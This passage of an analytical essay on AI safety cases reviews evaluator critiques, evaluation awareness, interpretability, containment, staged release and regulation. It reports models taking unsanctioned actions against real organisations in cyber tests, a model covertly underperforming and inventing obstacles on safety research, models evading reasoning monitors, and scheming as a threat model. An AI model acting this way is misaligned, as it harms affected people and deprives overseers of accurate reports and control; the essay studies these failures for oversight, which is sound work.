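The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a similar problem. It gave Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards against misuse off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the various incidents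 to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents, but knowing about them was not enough to prevent the incidents.

### METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's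 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) criticised for its small sample and for how Anthropic asked the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because it had since found in its own tests that the model could not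 do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

By November that inability argument was much weaker. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the August report and a good deal of other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model crosses it.

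In all these reviews, METR accepted the conclusion for reasons at least partly different from Anthropic's. That is reassuring about the models reviewed but less so about future ones, because the conclusions depended in large part on the models' limited capabilities, and no company is trying to keep its models' capabilities limited.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* also concerns models that already exist. Its cut-off date was about a month before publication, so it can provide little evidence about models still in training. OpenAI issued guidelines in September 2026 for safety cases that cover training, when a developer has to make decisions about an unfinished model. The developer can test a partly trained version, or forecast the final model's abilities from the computing power it plans to use. Neither method shows how the finished model will behave, so early in training the developer has to rely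 more on containing the model than on evidence that it is trustworthy. A safety case for training therefore needs new tests at each stage, followed by a decision about whether to continue.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured it by showing models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models seem to be better at telling. Mowshowitz's November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.

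Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if faulty models can detect the test and behave well during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and that sound models pass every test. If the tests would expose 90 per cent of faulty models, a pass lowers her estimate to about 0.5 per cent. If most faulty models detect the tests, so that only 20 per cent are exposed, a pass lowers it only to about 4 per cent. Running more tests of the same sort will not help much if the model detects those too.

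To show that their models are safe, developers rely mostly on tests that the models pass, and passes are becoming less informative. Models still misbehave in many tests, though, and a failure is informative even if the model knew about the test. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, therefore goes too far, at least for now, in arguing that future experiments will show almost nothing new about how models would behave if people weren't constraining them.

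One example is a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. But no violations in 300 attempts would rule out only rates above about one in 100. The result also can't show whether the model is more restrained or better at recognising this kind of test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, likewise writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on safety benchmarks.

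A model can also behave worse when it wrongly believes it is being tested. The Claude models that broke into real systems had instructions that described everything as a simulation, and a person who thought she was playing a game might act just as recklessly.

### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when told the work was meant to make AI safer, a fault that ordinary tests could easily miss. OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research, so they gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was to make AI safer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no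 gap.

The drop was associated with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But the model did worse without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

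This finding affects more than one of the four arguments. Inability arguments rely on low scores as evidence that a model can't do something, but GPT-6 Astra could do better than its scores on the safety tasks suggested. The comparison between matched tasks revealed this gap, which a developer with only the 10 per cent figure would have had no reason to suspect. The finding also weakens the case for deference, because companies increasingly use AI in the research that produces their safety evidence. If a model does poor work when testing a new safeguard and the developer doesn't notice, the developer may wrongly conclude that the safeguard is good.

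Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which has been one of the best sources of evidence about why models do things. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade such monitoring when researchers instructed it to, although it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules overall. OpenAI concluded in the model's system card that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on written reasoning. Mowshowitz notes a related problem at Anthropic, which admitted that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading quite a lot during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that graders reward.

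### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a neural network computes. In principle, this could reveal a fault that does not show in a model's behaviour or written reasoning. It would be especially useful against evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test. When it weakened them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests had therefore depended on recognising them, and researchers could not have learned this from its behaviour alone.

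Researchers can test such methods directly by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people can find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could do little more than talk to the model, did not. This supports giving auditors deep access, although the training data may have helped as much as the internals did.

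Other researchers train a "probe", a simple classifier that detects internal signs of something like dishonesty. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set one to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in their tests. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would still produce 10,000 false alarms. The researchers also had to use known examples of deception.

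The same is true of the planted objective. Nobody has a large set of models with confirmed hidden goals that arose naturally, so these tools' success rate on such models is unknown. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, refers to what a person could see with "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". For now, finding something worrying inside a model is a good reason to investigate, but finding nothing only modestly supports a claim that the model is safe.

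### Who checks these claims

METR has had increasing access to the companies it reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment it ran of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR (2026) now thinks regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than a single assessment of each model at release. This makes sense because companies often use their most capable models internally first, and Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 at all.

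In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They could then examine training as well as finished models, and check whether staff followed the company's safety rules. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, though its published criticisms show that it is willing to disagree. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank regulators, but a reviewer the company can dismiss is in a weaker position.

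An evaluator with inside access can check whether a company ran a test, whether its monitoring works as described and whether the public version of a report leaves out something important, but not a claim that is too vague to be wrong. Cotra thinks most of the companies' claims about losing control of AI are this vague, and that talk of "verifying" them is premature. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. Clymer and colleagues make the compatible proposal that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, which the regulator would read beside the developer's safety case.

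Governments can compel some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state. A company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the act does not set a maximum level of risk or require an outside audit, so a company can comply even if its argument for safety is weak.

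Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It can therefore check a developer's results in a way that California can't, though its testers will face the same problems with evaluation awareness as everyone else. Models that a company keeps for internal use are harder to oversee, because the act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it intends to comply with both laws. The framework covers OpenAI's released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

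Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the newest arrangement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises, and may find gaps like those METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Whether a company that keeps its promises is also safe depends on what the standards require, and the first auditors will have to start work before those standards exist.

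## Evidence about AI that could outlast a change of design

Most evidence that AI companies publish is about particular models, which they replace within months. To judge the next model early, or one built in a new way, an assessor needs evidence that still applies after the design changes. This evidence might come from patterns that predict how a new model will behave, limits on what a system can reach, rules about which designs developers may use, or a cautious release. Each of these applies to a new design only if something else stays the same.

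### Predicting how the next model will behave

Before training a model, developers can predict its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from the amount of data and computing power they plan to use. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, explains that this method often fails to predict individual abilities, which can appear abruptly as models grow. An assessor therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a model will be able to, for example, hack into a bank.

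Some misbehaviour may be easier to predict because it comes from the training data. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when this would happen. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, became clearly more common. In their best method, an AI agent reads the data and reports how it might corrupt a model. A simple statistical formula then combines scores based on that report with how often the misbehaviour emerged in other models and how often the target model already showed it.

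The researchers fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets they had not used for fitting. Given one case where misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability 80 per cent of the time. Misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of the cases, so always forecasting 22 per cent would have given an average squared error of about 0.17. The method's error was 0.134, which shows real but modest skill.

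That skill would carry over only if data affected the new model in much the same way as it affected the old ones. The five test models came from four developers, which is encouraging, but all were language models, and Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. They did not test reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which GPT-6 Astra's gap on safety research grew.

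A trend can also hold for small models and then mislead. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring how the effort needed to hold each risk at a fixed level grows with a model's capability. Canale proves that if this effort has several parts growing at different speeds, measurements on small models underestimate its growth in large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effort at capability N is

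100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5.

The second part makes up 1 per cent of the total when N is 1, half when N is 100, and 99 per cent when N is 10,000. A developer who studied only small models would hardly notice the second part, just as builders of short bridges hardly noticed the wind.

OpenAI has checked predictions of a model's behaviour against real use, though its method needs a finished model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the newer model misbehaved, and the researchers compared this with how often it misbehaved after release. For types of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's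 usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54 per cent of the time.

The simulation also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Predicting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave was harder. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The least accurate prediction was that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, which they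 may be able to fix.

These forecasts carry over only if people keep using the models in similar ways. They also depend on graders that can recognise misbehaviour, sometimes by reading the model's written reasoning. They predict common failures much better than rare ones, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a way to extrapolate rates of harmful behaviour to up to 1,000 times more queries. That could help if rare failures are extreme versions of common ones, but a failure with a separate cause might not appear in the smaller sample at all.

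The record is also short, because Williams and colleagues studied only four releases. Even if all four had counted as complete successes, the success-run formula would give only a 0.83 chance of success on the next release.

### Limits on what a system can reach

A computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever software it runs. Evidence about such a limit could still apply after a complete change of model, as long as the limit works without the model's cooperation and the model can't bypass it.

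More capable models make the second condition harder to meet. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sandbox may have contained an earlier model only because that model could not find its flaws. OpenAI sensibly tightened the isolation around Astra, but the old sandbox's clean record is weak evidence of how well the new one will work.

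How well a limit holds can also depend on whether the model tries to break it. In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried far more often than GPT-6 Astra. An assessor therefore needs to know how capable the models were that the barrier has withstood, and how persistently they tried to break it. Physical disconnection carries over to a new design better than a software rule does, provided someone checks that the cable is unplugged. The check is needed because a claim of disconnection can be false, as it was when Anthropic's testers told Claude that it had no internet access.

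A limit is especially valuable as a second line of argument. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in ten million missions and thinks it might otherwise fail once in 100. Her overall estimate is about one in 1,000. Strigini suggests looking for "backup claims" that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If strict limits would keep the rate to one in 10,000 in that case, her estimate becomes

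0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. This improves the estimate a hundredfold without any new evidence about the model.

Limits on what an AI system can do make it less valuable to customers, who pay for agents that can act. The limits also have to cover the people who use the system, because a model with no network connection can still persuade the person reading its answers, or write code that they run on a connected machine.

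### Designs that people can still assess

Governments or developers could also rule out designs that nobody knows how to assess. A dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows what such a rule might cover. An ordinary language model runs a fixed number of layers of computation for each word or part of a word it writes. To follow a long chain of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate steps, which people and monitors can read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra partly uses "recurrent depth", which runs some layers several times before the model writes anything. This saves computing power but lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

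A model's "opaque serial depth" is the longest chain of computation it can perform without writing anything readable. A limit on this depth could apply to designs that nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes that OpenAI has probably limited the repetition in Astra's computation enough to keep its opaque serial depth close to that of existing models. But a limit for each word may not be enough, because in some recurrent designs hidden results can pass from one word to the next, so a long chain of reasoning could build up over a whole answer.

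A rule about depth helps only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. OpenAI says the new design had little or nothing to do with this decline. If so, a limit on depth would not have prevented it. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that monitoring of written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

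A company that gives up an efficient design also falls behind competitors that keep it. Jetliner makers could be conservative partly because their rivals were too. The strictest restriction would allow only designs with mathematical guarantees, such as Guaranteed Safe AI. *Affirmative safety*, the 2024 proposal for regulating AI, suggests that governments might have to require such designs above some level of capability, if anyone finds one that works.

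### Widening use in stages

A developer can let a few people use a system first and admit more only while nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a clean record can justify, an amount they call the "confidence horizon". Their main example is driverless vehicles. In the simplest version, the horizon depends on the assessor's prior belief that the system has no dangerous faults. The calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

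To be 95 per cent confident of no accident, she needs these prior beliefs:

| Further use, compared with the clean record | Prior probability of no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

An assessor who wants to predict 100 times further ahead than her evidence covers has to start out almost as confident as she will end up. She can start with much less confidence if she wants to predict only a short way ahead.

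When use grows quickly, a safety record justifies confidence for less calendar time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use an AI model for 100 days without an accident, and the assessor's prior belief justifies five times as much further use. That is 500,000 person-days, or 500 days with the same number of users. If the company releases the model to a million people, they will reach that total in 12 hours.

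Few people would give a large AI model a 92 per cent chance of having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect that much confidence in complex road vehicles either, and they think their method suits simpler ones in mines and factories better. An assessor with no such belief could use the flat prior instead. If she widens use by a tenth of the clean record, the failure-free formula gives a chance of no failure of

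1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose that the developer updates the model first, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the update makes the old record worthless. If she assumes that the system will fail in that case, the chance of no failure drops to

0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.82.

The assumption is pessimistic, since a changed system may still be safe, but it shows that a fairly small doubt about an update can double the risk, from 9 to 18 per cent.

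The method requires that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues would allow an update if the developer convincingly shows that it does not reduce safety. Even then, more evidence from before the update eventually stops helping. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' winter-and-summer example, 200 clean summer situations alone give 84 per cent confidence. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it only to 90 per cent, and the gains are already shrinking.

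Widening use in small steps carries the same chance of an eventual failure as one large step to the same total. If the developer widens use by a tenth seven times, without any updates, the chance of no failure is 1/1.1⁷, or about 0.51. But small steps let the developer stop after the first failure, while few people are exposed. Bishop and colleagues would lose all confidence after a single early accident, which is reasonable for a system that should almost never have one.

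Staged use therefore relies on someone surviving the first failure and still being able to stop the system. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the worst AI failure would allow no second try, a failure during a small trial could do as much harm as one after full release. The relevant risk would then be the 49 per cent chance of a failure at some point. A clean record would also be little evidence of safety if the model behaved well only until it had enough access to succeed at something worse.

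### Whether companies could give high assurance

Gathering any of this evidence takes time. Some AI safety researchers argue that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to have strong safety cases ready for it. The proponent of the most detailed version of this argument considers AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, and sets a limit of 0.25 per cent on the total existential risk a company may cause over its lifetime. The proponent gives companies less than a 20 per cent chance of making a safety case that meets this limit if they build such AI within four years.

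One obstacle is theft. A company would need security that could withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, and the proponent thinks no company is likely to have it in time.

Another is "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. The proponent sees perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the evidence will be favourable enough to bring the probability of scheming down to about 3 per cent. The developer would then need another argument to cut the risk by a factor of about 12. Control is the natural candidate, but the proponent sees about a 40 per cent chance that a tenfold cut from control is infeasible, and a 25 per cent chance that even a fourfold cut is.

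If the favourable evidence and the tenfold cut were independent, a developer would have about a 9 per cent chance (0.15 × 0.6) of getting both, and even with both it would be slightly above the limit. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, perhaps adding six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

The argument's proponent also expects that companies probably wouldn't pause even if they believed they were causing a 5 per cent existential risk each year. A company that paused for long would lose its place among the leaders, and one that considered itself more responsible than its rivals might think that stopping would make the world less safe.

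These numbers are one person's judgements, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such things. A more optimistic researcher thinks that a couple of years of careful work could justify over 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence. Developers would start with an AI system they trust on limited tasks, have it help build and check a slightly stronger one, and repeat. This is probably the best answer to the time limit, because AI would do most of the work. But doubt accumulates with each step. A developer with 99 per cent confidence at each of ten steps ends up about 90 per cent sure, which is well short of 99.75 per cent. A flaw shared by every generation could also escape all ten checks.

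Others could object that the limit is too strict. A case for keeping risk below 5 per cent would be easier to make, although the proponent thinks it would probably need the same security. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report even though it covered much weaker models than the argument does, which supports the argument's first half.

The prediction that companies would continue is less secure because it assumes that governments will not stop them. Under the *Affirmative safety* proposal, a regulator would set acceptable levels for several kinds of risk, and developers would have to show that their risks were below those levels before building or releasing a high-risk system. Its example limit for a widespread loss of control is one in 100,000, which is 250 times stricter than 0.25 per cent. The example has no stated period, so a real rule would have to specify whether the limit applied to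 each year, each model or a company's lifetime.

Developers could support their safety case with evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about their own security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one suggested test, developers would receive a mixture of models that behave identically, some of them trained to deceive, and try to identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone. A team that passed would have a tool that might work on later models, although deception planted for a test may differ from deception that arises unintentionally.

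The burden of proof stays with the developer whatever the design, so a regulator doesn't have to predict how the next system will work. Like two-step licensing of reactors, the proposal also covers the period before anything is built. A rule that binds every company would remove much of the competitive pressure not to pause, at least within one country. But it would not create the missing evidence, so if the high-assurance argument is right, the rule would for some years amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Its supporters should expect that result, though they could reasonably accept it.

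### Results that would count against a claim

If NASA's managers had agreed beforehand that any erosion of the Shuttle's seals would stop the flights, they would have found it harder to claim that the damaged seals still had a safety margin. AI developers can similarly agree, before they collect evidence, on which results would lower their confidence or force a new assessment.

Williams and colleagues registered three predictions about GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. One was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about three of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and they found none. Another was that their simulation would beat the assumption that nothing had changed, but they reported that it didn't.

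A developer should also commit in advance to what it will do when a prediction fails. If it relied on such forecasts, it could commit to a new assessment whenever a forecast was wrong by at least a factor of five, a rule the 21-fold error would have triggered. If its safety case depended on containment, it could reopen the case when a model found any route out, or when a new model was better at hacking than those that had tested the barrier. A case that relied on written reasoning would lapse if monitors began to miss more of the sabotage that testers planted. After an accident during staged use, the developer would return to a smaller stage and start counting again from zero.

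GPT-6 Astra shows why developers should choose these results early. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But Astra was also harder to monitor, and a model might receive fewer flags only because it hides its reasoning better. Transformer reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found its own tests of little use because the model so often recognised them. Anyone who decides afterwards which result matters most can easily choose the reassuring one. A rule written beforehand could have required evidence of improvement other than fewer flags if the model became harder to monitor.

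If the thresholds are too sensitive, people will learn to ignore the alarms. A developer that checks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at each release. It could require stronger evidence for each alarm, or repeat the check on fresh data before acting. But it should choose before the first alarm, because afterwards a launch date may depend on the choice.
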